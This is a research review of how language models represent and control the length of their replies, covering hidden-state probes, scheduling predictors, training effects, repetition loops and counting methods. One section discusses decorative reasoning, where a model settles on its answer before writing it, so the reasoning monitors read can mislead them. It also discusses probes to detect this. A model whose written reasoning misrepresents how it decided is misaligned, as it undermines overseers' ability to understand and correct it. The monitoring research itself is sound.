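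The source sentences vary in length, and the summaries are on average less than half as long. The fifth token of a summary comes 25 positions later after a 40-token sentence than after a 15-token one, and many summaries are shorter than 25 tokens. A probe that could read only a token's position in the whole sequence would therefore probably make large errors. The second layer seems to contain something closer to the distance from the start of the summary, which an attention head could compute by measuring from a marker. But the summaries mostly follow the order of the source sentence, so the model's place in that sentence may also have helped the probe.

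These summaries are far shorter than a 2,000-token reply. A convincing test for longer replies would have to vary the prompt length widely, so that position alone could not give the answer.

### Length predictors built for scheduling

Companies that run language models can shorten the average wait for a reply by predicting reply lengths. Suppose a server handles one reply at a time, and two requests arrive together, one needing 1,000 tokens and the other 50. If the server starts with the long one, the replies finish after 1,000 and 1,050 tokens, an average of 1,025. If it starts with the short one, the average falls to 550. To choose this order, the server needs a prediction of which reply will be shorter before it generates either.

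The text of a request gives a good indication of how long the reply will be. Qiu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Interactive LLM Serving with Proxy Model-based Sequence Length Prediction*, trained BERT, a small, older language model, to predict reply lengths from the conversation so far. BERT had no access to the model that would answer, but it put 61.5% of replies in the correct one of five length classes, compared with 20% for random guessing. Serving requests in order of predicted reply length, shortest first, cut the average completion time by 30.5% to 39.6%.

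If another program can predict length from the request alone, a probe on the hidden states may be detecting only the topic and type of request.

Later schedulers used the model's own hidden states. *Don't Stop Me Now* (2024) introduced TRAIL, which starts with a length estimate from BERT and updates it at every token with a small classifier on the model's middle layers. According to *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025), TRAIL cut the average delay by a factor of 1.66 to 2.01 on the Alpaca instruction dataset. In *When Will the Tokens End?* (2025), Piotrowski, Bystroński and colleagues also predicted how many tokens were left at each step, using a neural network that treats the model's layers as connected nodes. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) concludes that hidden states already contain enough information to predict length.

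Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OUTLETS*, compared several kinds of predictor. Their own builds on a draft network, a small add-on that guesses several tokens ahead so that the main model can check them together. These are the average errors, in tokens, for predictions on Alpaca before the reply begins:

| Predictor | Llama 3.1 8B (average reply 250 tokens) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (average reply 726 tokens) |
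|---|---|---|
| OUTLETS | 46.0 | 172.1 |
| Small network on the model's hidden states | 46.8 | 189.0 |
| BERT, from the prompt alone | 102.9 | 200.0 |
| The model's own stated estimate | 285.1 | 656.2 |

For Llama, access to the hidden states cut BERT's error by more than half. For Qwen3 it made little difference, so the prompt alone may provide much of what a probe finds in its hidden states.

The models' own estimates were very poor. Llama's replies averaged 250 tokens, so guessing zero for every reply would give an average error of 250 tokens, and Llama's stated estimates were worse than that. Yet a small network given Llama's hidden states could predict the length with an error of 47 tokens. Hidden states can therefore contain information that the model can't report. The comparison may be unfair to Qwen3, a reasoning model, which might have left its reasoning tokens out of its estimate.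 Wen and colleagues also used a simple prompt, and a model trained to estimate its reply length might do better.

### How well a linear probe estimates the tokens left

A neural network can compute a length from hidden states that contain only clues to it. A linear probe can do much less computation, because it only multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) used linear probes for this reason. The team works at the research institute Mila, McGill University and the AI safety nonprofit LawZero.

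They trained two probes on the hidden states from all layers. One reads the last token of the prompt and predicts the total length of the reply. Subtracting one for each token the model writes turns this prediction into a countdown:

tokens left = predicted length − tokens written, or zero if that is negative

The other probe makes a new estimate at every token and is not given the number of tokens written. If it is more accurate than the countdown, the hidden states during the reply contain information that the first probe could not get from the prompt.

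Merzouk and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up four-token answer, where the true numbers of tokens left are 4, 3, 2 and 1. A countdown that starts too high gives 9, 8, 7 and 6, so it is off by 5 at every token. The per-token probe gives 6, 3, 4 and 1, which goes up at one point but is off by only 1 on average.

The simplest baseline always predicts the median number of tokens left, calculated across the dataset. No other fixed number has a lower average error. A useful probe has to do better, because otherwise it may have learned only how long replies in the dataset tend to be.

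The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Mistral 7B on seven datasets. Two are synthetic and ask the model to count up to a number between 0 and 300, or down from one. The others are GSM8K (grade-school maths), MATH (competition maths), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions), OpenThoughts-1k (problems with long reasoning) and TriviaQA (short factual questions). These are the average errors for Llama, in tokens, over every position in the replies:

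| Dataset | Median | Countdown | Per-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Counting down | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

The per-token probe had a lower error than the median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of them, including all six for Mistral.

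In two combinations the methods were within a token of each other, and in the other five the countdown was better by more than a token. Those five were Llama and Olmo on both counting up and OpenThoughts-1k, and Olmo on MMLU-Pro. The countdown uses an exact count of the tokens written, while the probe has to estimate progress from the hidden states. The probe's worse results in those five suggest that the hidden states don't always represent progress accurately in a form that a linear probe can read.

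The two counting tasks support the same conclusion. When a model counts down to zero, the number it has just written almost determines how much is left, and the probe is off by only 4.4 tokens. When it counts up, the amount left is the difference between the target and the current number. The probe's error is then eight times as large, even though both numbers are in the text.

Part of the probe's error comes from the randomness of sampling. Merzouk and colleagues had Llama answer each GSM8K problem ten times. On average, the length of one reply differed by 34.8 tokens from the median of the other nine. The first probe, which predicted the total length from the prompt, was off by 42.3 tokens, so even a much better probe could not have reduced the error by much. Predicting the median length for every problem gave an error of 58.7 tokens.

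A simple statistical model that used only the length and vocabulary of the problem had an error of 50.5, so the wording of the problem can account for about half of the probe's improvement over the median. The per-token result is harder to explain this way, because a prediction made from the prompt cannot change with what the model then writes. A per-token probe trained with the correct numbers shuffled within each reply had an error of 67.6, close to the median's 70.2. The real probe must therefore have tracked progress through each reply as well as differences between replies.

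In Qwen3-4B, the estimate improved mostly through the middle third of the network, much later than the second layer, where Moon and colleagues found the number of tokens written. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the estimate had an error of 32.8 on GSM8K, compared with 85.8 for the median. This suggests that the larger model also contains the information, but the researchers ran the test only once and did not test frontier models.

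More seriously, the study leaves out every reply that reached its cap of 1,024 tokens, because the true number of tokens left in those replies is unknown. For Llama, this removed at most 0.5% of replies on GSM8K but 14% to 16% on MATH and up to 37.5% on OpenThoughts-1k. Wen and colleagues likewise dropped replies of more than 2,048 tokens. The published errors therefore describe replies that ended on their own, and may not hold for long replies that an output cap cuts off.

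### Transfer between kinds of text

If hidden states contained a general-purpose gauge of the tokens left, a probe trained on one dataset should work on others. Merzouk and colleagues tested this by comparing each transferred probe with the median of the new dataset:

| Training data | Test data | Better than the median |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Any other dataset | 29 of 44 |
| Ordinary questions | Counting tasks | 10 of 18 |
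| Counting tasks | Any other dataset | 2 of 28 |
| Counting tasks | Ordinary questions | 0 of 22 |

Probes trained on the counting tasks succeeded on another task only twice, both times when trained on counting up and tested on counting down. A Llama probe trained on counting up had an error of 228.9 tokens on MMLU-Pro, compared with 172.5 for always predicting the median. A Llama probe trained on OpenThoughts-1k did better than the median on both counting tasks and on MMLU-Pro, but not on GSM8K.

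The researchers suggest that a probe trained on counting can succeed by reading the number in the prompt, which doesn't help with a history question. Ordinary questions vary much more, so a probe trained on them has to find something that relates to length across many questions. These probes still failed in 15 of 44 tests, so what they find is only partly general.

The failures don't prove that the information is missing. A probe's estimates can track the number of tokens left in a new dataset but all be, for example, 100 tokens too high. They would then be less accurate than the median, although subtracting 100 from each would correct them.

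### The jump at "Wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" when they are about to question what they just wrote. Reconsidering usually adds text, so a good estimate of the tokens left should rise after "Wait".

Merzouk and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, because the larger models rarely made mistakes there. Llama never wrote "Wait" in 1,313 replies, while Qwen3-4B wrote it 55 times in 45 of its 1,287 replies. The probe's estimate rose by 72.8 tokens on average at these points and went up 95% of the time. At other tokens from similar points in similar replies, it fell by 0.7 on average. Of 7,938 different tokens, "Wait" produced the largest average rise.

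In the most striking example, the estimate rose from 71 tokens to 277. About 800 were actually left, so the estimate moved in the right direction but was still far too low. All 55 cases came from the half of the replies on which the probe was least accurate.

The jump has two possible explanations. The model's hidden states may register that more work is coming, or the probe may have learned that "Wait" usually comes before a long stretch of text, and so raises its estimate whenever it detects that word. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because the comparison tokens were all words other than "Wait". A better test would compare a "Wait" that leads to a new attempt with one that doesn't.

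### Whether the model uses the estimate

A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Hidden states contain many things that correlate with length. For example, they presumably differ between the first and last lines of a solution, so a probe can learn that few tokens follow a last line. The model may stop there because the problem is solved, without estimating length.

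*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, a 2025 paper, counts it as evidence of planning whenever an attribute of the reply, such as its length, can be predicted from the prompt. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" because their results don't show that the model uses the length estimate.

The researchers tested whether changing the hidden states changes the length. For each token Llama wrote on GSM8K, they added a multiple of the probe's weights to the hidden state at layer 24. Pushing towards a lower estimate cut the average reply from 227 tokens to 155, and pushing equally hard towards a higher one raised it to 283. Smaller pushes gave lengths in between, in the expected order. The unmodified model still gave the text a reasonably high probability, but the researchers did not measure whether the answers were still correct.

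Other layers gave less orderly results. At layer 8, a small push towards longer replies made them shorter, and at layer 16 the same push made 67% of replies reach the cap. The researchers chose layer 24 after trying all three.

They also did not try pushing in a random direction, which might have changed the length as well. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) gives some support for this possibility. Pushing reasoning models towards or away from a decision to call an outside tool usually made their reasoning much longer, although the direction had been chosen for the decision and not for length. That study did include a control, in which pushing along an unrelated direction of similar size never changed the decision.

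In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a linear probe to predict how many reasoning tokens a model would write, before it wrote the first one. The correlation was above 0.8 on MATH. They then subtracted the average hidden state for the easiest problems from the averages for harder ones to get a direction. Adding this direction to the hidden states made the models reason for longer, and subtracting it made them reason less, while the length of the final answer stayed about the same. They traced this effect as far as the step where the model stops reasoning.

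Subtracting the direction also raised the score of the marker that ends the reasoning, and it affected this marker much more than random tokens or the end token. So something in these models' hidden states affects the probability that reasoning stops. But the direction comes from differences in difficulty, so it may represent how hard the problem seems. A model that works longer on hard problems will write more tokens even if it never estimates how many.

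Moon and colleagues ran a similar test on the number of tokens written. They found the individual coordinates in the second layer that best predicted the step number, and multiplied them by a fixed factor while the model wrote. In one example, Llama 2 13B normally shortened a 22-word sentence to seven words. Multiplying ten of these coordinates by −10 produced 19 words, and multiplying them by 10 produced six. Changing the ten least informative coordinates had no effect, which makes it less likely that disturbing the model in any way would have done the same.

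The method controlled length in newer models such as Llama 3 only after the researchers had trained them further on the summarising task. These models use grouped-query attention, which saves memory by sharing some of the attention computation between heads. Yet the step number was just as easy to read from Llama 3 8B, with an R-squared of about 0.98. The newer models may spread the information over many coordinates, so changing a few has little effect, or they may not use it in this task.

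Gurnee and colleagues erased or replaced the character count for line breaks. Merzouk and colleagues did not do this with the estimate of the tokens left, so it remains unknown whether a model uses that estimate in ordinary writing.

### Detecting early commitment to an answer

Merzouk and colleagues are interested in length mainly because of the safety question of whether a model's action is already settled before it writes its reasoning. People who monitor AI systems often read that reasoning to find out why a model acted as it did. If the action was settled first, the reasoning may have no effect on the outcome and could mislead the people reading it.

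Researchers can use the number of tokens left in a reply as a stand-in for whether the model has committed to an answer, because they can't observe commitment directly but can count the tokens exactly once the reply is finished. If a model writes "Wait" and is really reconsidering, it should have more left to write, so the estimate of remaining tokens should rise. If the estimate stays flat, the researchers would take that as a sign of decorative reasoning. Software could also end the reasoning early if it detected that the model had already settled on an answer.

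Merzouk and colleagues have not yet shown that this works. The estimate did not rise at about three of the 55 occurrences of "Wait", and they did not test whether the reasoning there was decorative. Length is also an indirect sign of whether a model has settled on an answer, because it may still have 200 tokens of working to write out after choosing one, or may be about to guess while undecided.

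*Therefore I am. I Think* tests commitment more directly by probing for the decision itself. Before a model began reasoning, probes of its hidden states could predict whether it would call a tool, and altering those states changed some of the decisions.

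## If the information is there, why do models not stop at the limit?

Most training does little to link a model's stop probability to a requested limit. A model learns when to end text from finished documents, from example replies of limited length, and from rewards that depend mainly on quality or correctness. The stopping habits it learns this way rarely depend on the number in a user's request. A model that starts repeating itself may also have almost no chance of stopping.

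Models normally don't receive the output cap, which explains why they don't stop before reaching it. Overrunning a limit stated in the prompt is harder to explain.

### Learning to stop from finished texts

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers add an end token to every training example (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026), so the model learns to predict the end from whatever cues come before it.

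In ordinary documents, the content is usually a much better cue than the length for where the text will end. Suppose that about one in 500 of the documents that reach token 500 end there, so the position alone gives a stop probability of 1/500. If the text is a letter and the writer has just signed it, the probability may be one in two, and knowing the position adds almost nothing. A model that relies on content cues when a user asks for 2,000 tokens will stop early if the answer seems complete after 800, and will run over if it is still in the middle of an argument at 2,000.

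The experiments in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* complicate this explanation. In one task, small networks translated commands such as "walk left twice" into lists of actions. The researchers trained them on lists up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones. They scored each network twice, once with the network deciding where to stop and once with the end token blocked and the list cut at the correct length. These are some of the results for transformers:

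| Longest list in training | Correct when the network decides | Correct when the researchers decide |
|---|---|---|
| 22 actions | 0% | 53% |
| 28 | 0% | 57% |
| 33 | 0% | 77% |
| 36 | 0% | 100% |

With a training limit of 36 actions, the typical network got every action right on longer lists when it didn't have to decide where to end, but failed all of those lists when it did. The networks tended to stop too early. The command fully determines the list, so a network that tracked completed content would have continued. The researchers concluded that the networks based stopping on something close to absolute position. Training can therefore teach a network to stop by length, but in this case it taught the networks that lists never get very long.

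A network can also learn to count down when the task requires it. In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) trained small recurrent networks to copy a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times and then end. The copies are identical, so the network can stop correctly only by counting, and the networks stopped at the right step on every test sequence. In one of the two designs Dräger tested, the hidden states encoded the number of steps left. When Dräger shifted these states to the values for one fewer copy, the networks stopped one copy earlier, and the whole shortened output was correct in 94.4% of new sequences.

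Both results suggest that a network learns to stop based on whichever cue works in its training data. The cue was position for the lists of actions and the number of steps left for the copies. For most documents, it is probably the content. The evidence is good for small networks that do a single task, but only indirect for large chat models.

### Habits from fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a chat model on example requests and replies. If almost none of the example replies exceed 2,000 words, the model gets almost no training in writing past that length.

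In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. None of the models averaged much more than 2,000 words at any requested length. The researchers checked that output caps had not truncated the replies. Average length fell for requests above 10,000 words because the models refused more often.

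They then tested the cause directly. They took 180,000 examples that GLM-4's developers had used for fine-tuning, removed the replies above a certain length, and fine-tuned the nine-billion-parameter version of the model on the rest:

| Longest reply allowed | Share of examples kept | Longest output of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 | 98% | about 900 |
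| 2,000 | 99.9% | about 1,800 |

The second and third training sets differ by only 1.9% of the examples, or about 3,400 replies, yet the model's longest output doubled. GLM-4 had seen much longer texts in pretraining, so fine-tuning must have set the lower maximum. But removing long replies also removes most requests for long replies. The model may therefore have learned less about following such requests, as well as learning to write shorter replies.

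The reverse also worked. After Bai and colleagues added 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words, models could write more than 10,000 words. The 2,000-word ceiling no longer applies to the best models, since GPT-6 Astra's planning briefs in MA-Bench averaged about 7,000 words without a length limit.

Later work suggests that fine-tuning on long examples can also make a model worse at short targets. In *LARFT*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 8,732 examples whose requests stated the exact length of the reply, from 10 to 4,000 words. They tested the models on LIFEBENCH, on Bai and colleagues' benchmark of longer writing tasks, and on a benchmark of mostly short replies. The first two columns are scores out of 100, and the third is the average error in words:

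| Model | LIFEBENCH | Longer writing tasks | Error on short replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.0 → 26.9 | 76.4 → 79.9 | 28.8 → 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8 → 30.1 | 78.9 → 82.0 | 24.0 → 47.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.9 → 29.0 | 57.7 → 73.1 | 11.8 → 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 → 42.6 | 64.8 → 80.9 | 12.7 → 54.4 |

Every training example had exactly the length its request stated, but the models became less precise overall. Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Long replies contain more tokens, so they may dominate the training. Fine-tuning also never shows the model a reply that is too long or too short.

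If a model has a habitual reply length, it should stop too early when a user asks for more than that length and too late when a user asks for less. The evidence for early stopping is strong, because when Bai and colleagues changed the training data, the maximum output length changed with it. The evidence for late stopping is weaker. The errors on short replies fit the explanation, but the scores don't show how many of those replies were too long.

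### Rewards in preference training

Many developers next train the model on preferences. People compare pairs of replies, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which one they will choose, and the chat model learns to write replies that get a high score. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Suppose people choose a 600-word reply over a similar 400-word one 60% of the time. To predict this, the reward model has to score the longer reply higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.4. Training then favours longer replies, even for a user who asked for 400 words, unless the people comparing replies mark down those that break length limits. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of such correlations between length and reward.

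This mechanism would make models stop late. It is plausible, but its effect on current models is hard to judge from outside, because companies publish little about how they train their best models. *DAPO* (2025) reports a similar lack of published training detail for reasoning models and describes an open alternative.

### Truncated attempts in reinforcement learning

Developers train reasoning models further on problems whose answers software can check. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely. Each attempt has an output cap, so developers must decide how to treat attempts that reach it.

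The simplest choice is to count a truncated attempt as a failure. In DAPO, a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns −1. Its developers argue that penalizing truncated attempts punishes sound reasoning for being long, which gives the model a misleading training signal, so they tried two remedies.

The first, overlong filtering, leaves truncated attempts out of the training update. The second, soft overlong punishment, reduces the reward gradually as an attempt nears the cap. In DAPO's main experiment the cap was 20,480 tokens, and the penalty was

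0 for attempts of up to 16,384 tokens

(length − 16,384) ÷ 4,096 for longer ones

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and one of 20,480 tokens earns 0. Both score higher than a short wrong answer, which earns −1. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, filtering raised accuracy from 30% to 36%. The penalty, added later in the sequence of changes, raised it from 38% to 41%. These figures don't measure how well the model stops.

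Filtering can remove the incentive to finish at all. If training uses only finished attempts, it maximises

share correct among finished attempts = share finished and correct ÷ share finished

Suppose one model finishes 90% of its attempts and gets 60% of those right, so it solves 54% of the problems. Another model finishes only 10% but gets 80% of those right, so it solves 8%. The filtered objective scores the second model higher.

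*EasyPPO* (2026) reports this failure in practice. Its method trains two networks, the model itself and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. When the researchers filtered truncated attempts out of both networks' updates, the reward among finished attempts rose, but the share of truncated attempts approached 100%. They solved this by filtering only the model's updates and letting the critic learn from every attempt, which encourages the model to finish whenever finished attempts tend to get more reward than truncated ones.

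Other experiments also found that filtering leads to longer replies, but their results on accuracy differ. In *VL Norm* (2025), a three-billion-parameter model trained on a number puzzle wrote the longest replies with filtering and the shortest with the penalty, and neither technique improved its results. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that filtering helped in an early stage of training with a cap of about 8,000 tokens, where it avoided noise from penalising truncated attempts. In the last stage, with a cap of about 32,000, the model did better without filtering and wrote more concise replies.

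Researchers still used DAPO's penalty in 2026. In *ReSPO* (2026), the penalty starts at 4,096 tokens and reaches 1 at the cap of 8,192. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) applies the penalty over a buffer of 2,048 tokens. It also gives −2 to an attempt with no final answer in the required format and −1 to a wrong answer, so an attempt that runs out of tokens before answering scores lower than a wrong guess.

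These penalties depend on a length set in the training settings, not on a limit given in the prompt. DAPO penalizes responses longer than about 16,000 tokens, but it adds no penalty for exceeding 500 tokens when a user asks for 500.

Extra reasoning below the threshold carries no penalty. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) looked for the earliest step at which a model's trial answer matched its final answer. Across five reasoning models, 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step. Some of this was probably useful checking, since further reasoning could have changed the answer. But the result also shows that reasoning models often continue long after they have an answer, which is hard to explain if they stop as soon as the content is complete.

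Penalizing truncated attempts therefore makes models stop earlier, while filtering them out allows models to keep writing. The experiments are good evidence of this for open models, although the size of the effect varies with the cap, the task and the training method.

### Knowing the length and acting on it

In *LARFT*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether learning to count words helps a model stop at a requested length. They trained models on counting and on length control, separately and together.

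For the counting task, they gave a model its own earlier reply and trained it to state the number of words. The correct answer is easy to compute, so even a reply that missed its target can serve as a correct example for counting. For length control, they used reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = max(0, 1 − |words written − words requested| ÷ words requested)

When a user asks for 500 words, a reply of 400 or 600 words gets a reward of 0.8, and a reply of 1,000 words or more gets 0. Unlike DAPO's penalty, this reward depends on the length the user requested.

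Training only on counting barely changed how well the models kept to a requested length. Llama 3.2 3B's score on LIFEBENCH went from 40.9 to 40.7, and Qwen2.5 3B's from 46.0 to 46.8. But when Zhang and colleagues added reinforcement learning, the models that had first been trained to count scored 3.9 points higher on average than models trained with reinforcement learning alone.

Training both skills together worked best. LARFT, the combined method, adds the two training losses:

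total loss = length-control loss + λ × counting loss

The weight λ starts at 0.01 and falls to zero during training, so counting matters most at the start. These are the LIFEBENCH scores for targets of up to 4,000 words:

| Model | Original | Reinforcement learning alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
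| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 67.4 | 77.5 |

For Qwen2.5 7B, the average deviation from the requested length fell from 31% to 17% with reinforcement learning alone, and to 11% with both.

Reinforcement learning alone produced about two-thirds of the total improvement. Rewarding a model for stopping in the right place therefore helped much more than teaching it to count, although counting made the reward more effective.

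How much counting contributes is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report that combined training beat training on counting first by 2.95 points on average. Adding the 3.9 points by which counting first beat reinforcement learning alone puts combined training about 6.9 points ahead of reinforcement learning alone, but the scores in the table give a gap of 9.5. Additional training of any kind could also explain part of the benefit. The counting task also used finished texts, not a running count during writing.

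A model that has information about its output length but does not use it to decide when to stop can write too much or too little, because it falls back on its other habits. The evidence is moderately strong, since it comes from direct training experiments, but these are from a single study of four small models.

### Repetition loops

Each time a model repeats a sentence, the context contains one more copy of it, which makes another copy more likely. This leaves less and less probability for other tokens, including the end token.

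In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) repeated a sentence up to 200 times in the input to 11 open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded the probability each model assigned to the token that would continue the loop. After 200 repetitions, the typical log-odds in favour of that token were between 6 and 18, depending on the model. At log-odds of 6, all other tokens have a combined chance of about 1 in 400, and at 18 the chance is about 1 in 66 million.

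Chen and Wang did not measure the end token separately, but its probability at those steps cannot exceed the total left over after the loop token. In the second case, a signal that the limit had passed would have to raise the end token's score by at least 18 to make it as likely as the loop token, so even a model with an accurate count could fail to stop.

A common software setting called top-p can make this worse. It keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9, and discards the rest. Once the next token in the loop has a probability of at least 0.9, it is the only candidate, so the chance of stopping is zero. For half of the sentences, this was true at every token after five to 71 repetitions, depending on the model.

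However, discarding tokens is not the main cause. Chen and Wang also gave Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B prompts for structured text, such as tables and lists. With the usual settings, 59 of 360 replies from Qwen and 54 of 360 from Llama looped until they reached the cap of 3,000 tokens. With no tokens discarded and a temperature of 0.6, 53 replies from Qwen and 40 from Llama still did.

Loops account for most of the extreme overruns in small reasoning models. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven open models programming tasks with a cap of about 32,000 tokens. On several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the replies hit the cap while still reasoning and so contained no code. Across all combinations, 94% of the replies that ran out this way contained a loop, compared with 1% of those that reached an answer after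 more than 16,000 reasoning tokens.

Telling the models to use at most 8,000 reasoning tokens had little effect on most. Only OLMo3-7B improved substantially, and its share of replies over that budget fell from 36% to 22%. Twist and colleagues used greedy decoding, which encourages loops, so the 94% figure may be too high for ordinary sampling.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) traced many loops to imperfect learning. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the outputs of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its replies to AIME problems, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%. In one case, the small model kept restating a fact about the problem. When the researchers had QwQ-32B continue from just before the final loop, it made progress.

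They explain this with a simple probability model. Suppose the larger model makes progress 70% of the time and restates a fact 30% of the time. If the smaller one can't identify the right step among five possible next steps, it splits the 70% evenly among them, giving each 14%. Restating the fact still has a 30% probability, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. Higher temperatures made loops much rarer, but the smaller model's replies remained longer than the larger one's.

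Loops can only make a model stop late, and they don't explain ordinary misses, such as writing 560 words when asked for 500. They also seem to be much less common in stronger models. For *Circular Reasoning* (2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues built 700 problems intended to provoke loops, including long divisions and logical paradoxes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with reasoning, looped on about 5%. Those two models never looped on problems from AIME 2025.

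Newer models can also reason at great length and still stop. In *OEIS-Equiv* (2026), general-purpose models including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried to write formal proofs with a cap of 128,000 tokens. Their median reply lengths ranged from 60,800 to 114,000 tokens, and most replies ended on their own, although nearly all the proofs failed.

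## What helps models stop nearer to a limit?

Models stop much nearer to a limit when they can see a running count as they write, or when their training rewards them for keeping to a requested length. One small model came within ten tokens of its target in 58% of its summaries when software gave it a running count, up from 15%. These methods still miss sometimes. Only a cap in the serving software guarantees that a reply stays within its limit, but the cap may leave the text unfinished.

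### A running count from the software

After finding that three small open models were poor at estimating the length of their own summaries, Xiao and colleagues had software do the counting. It pauses the model at the end of each sentence, counts the tokens so far and adds the number to the text:

```
The agency spent $2 billion on repairs in 2019. <used_tokens=212>
Auditors later questioned a third of the contracts. <used_tokens=223>
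```

The prompt explains what the numbers mean, and the model needs no extra training. These are the results for summaries of government reports with targets of 100 to 400 tokens, without and with the running count. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, scored the quality:

| Model | Within ten tokens of the target | Average error in tokens | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12% → 21% | 58 → 61 | 4.94 → 4.64 |
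| Qwen3-8B | 15% → 58% | 52 → 23 | 4.96 → 4.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% → 41% | 109 → 34 | 4.78 → 4.64 |

If the models had already been using an accurate count of their own, an external count should have helped much less. But each inserted number is also a reminder of the limit. Inserting reminders without a number would show how much of the improvement comes from the count itself.

With the count, more of Qwen3-4B's summaries came close to the target, but the average error rose slightly because the rest missed by more. The figures imply that summaries outside the ten-token range missed by about 65 tokens on average without the count and about 77 with it.

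Even with an accurate count, a model can still miss a token target, because it gets the count only between sentences. At 385 tokens out of 400, it can stop 15 tokens short or add a sentence, which has to be between 5 and 25 tokens long to finish within ten tokens of the target. When the target was a number of sentences, the model got the count when it had to decide whether to stop, and Qwen3-8B wrote the right number 79% of the time, up from 36%.

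Quality fell more on general questions, where Qwen3-8B's score dropped from 7.83 to 6.78. Its average length error did not improve, although 37% of its answers came within ten tokens of the target, up from 9%. Xiao and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave a worse answer in trying to reach the target length. The model evidently had to learn how to use the count, since adding one worked example to the prompt brought quality back to 7.83 and cut the average error from 61 tokens to 10.

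Fine-tuning can also teach a model to stop nearer to a limit. After training on its own answers with token counts inserted, Qwen3-8B stopped within ten tokens of the limit 48% of the time, with a quality score of 8.01. After training on answers without counts, it did so 31% of the time and scored 8.14. The model also learned at least four times faster with counts.

The counts add few tokens. If each takes six tokens and sentences average 20 words, a 500-word reply needs about 150 extra tokens. The pauses may add more overhead, because servers generate many replies together and stopping one disrupts the batch. Placing counts inside sentences seems to harm the writing. MarkerGen, an earlier method that does this, brought 57% of Llama's summaries within ten tokens, but their quality score was only 3.11.

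### Checking the length and trying again

Software can also measure a finished reply and ask for another if the length is wrong. *Length Controlled Generation for Black-box LLMs*, by Gu, Wang and colleagues, uses a statistical sampling method to do this efficiently. The method needs no access to the model's weights, so it works with commercial models.

A developer can enforce a limit by rejecting every reply that exceeds it, but may wait a long time for one that fits. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled solutions to competition maths problems until the reasoning took fewer than 3,500 tokens, which required an average of 655 attempts per problem.

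### A count that the model writes

A model can also write the count itself. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, ask the model to put a number before every word, starting at the target and going down by one each time. A six-word reply might look like this:

```
<6>Tides <5>rise <4>because <3>the <2>Moon <1>pulls. <0>
```

Software then removes the markers, leaving "Tides rise because the Moon pulls." The model only has to subtract one from the last number and stop at zero, so it doesn't need to track how many words it has written.

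Models that normally miss a word target can hit it exactly if they use markers to count in the text. When asked for passages of 1 to 1,000 English words, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 1.9% of the time without markers and 94.2% with them. DeepSeek-V3 went from 0.7% to 86.8%.

The results are weaker on harder tasks. Xie and Lee report in their abstract that GPT-4.1 hit the exact length more than 95% of the time when answering varied questions, but the figure in their detailed results is 74.9%, compared with 9.7% without markers. The quality score fell from 4.84 to 4.06. On LIFEBENCH's "equal to" instructions, which go up to 8,192 words, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 39% of the time, and its average deviation fell from 22% to 6%.

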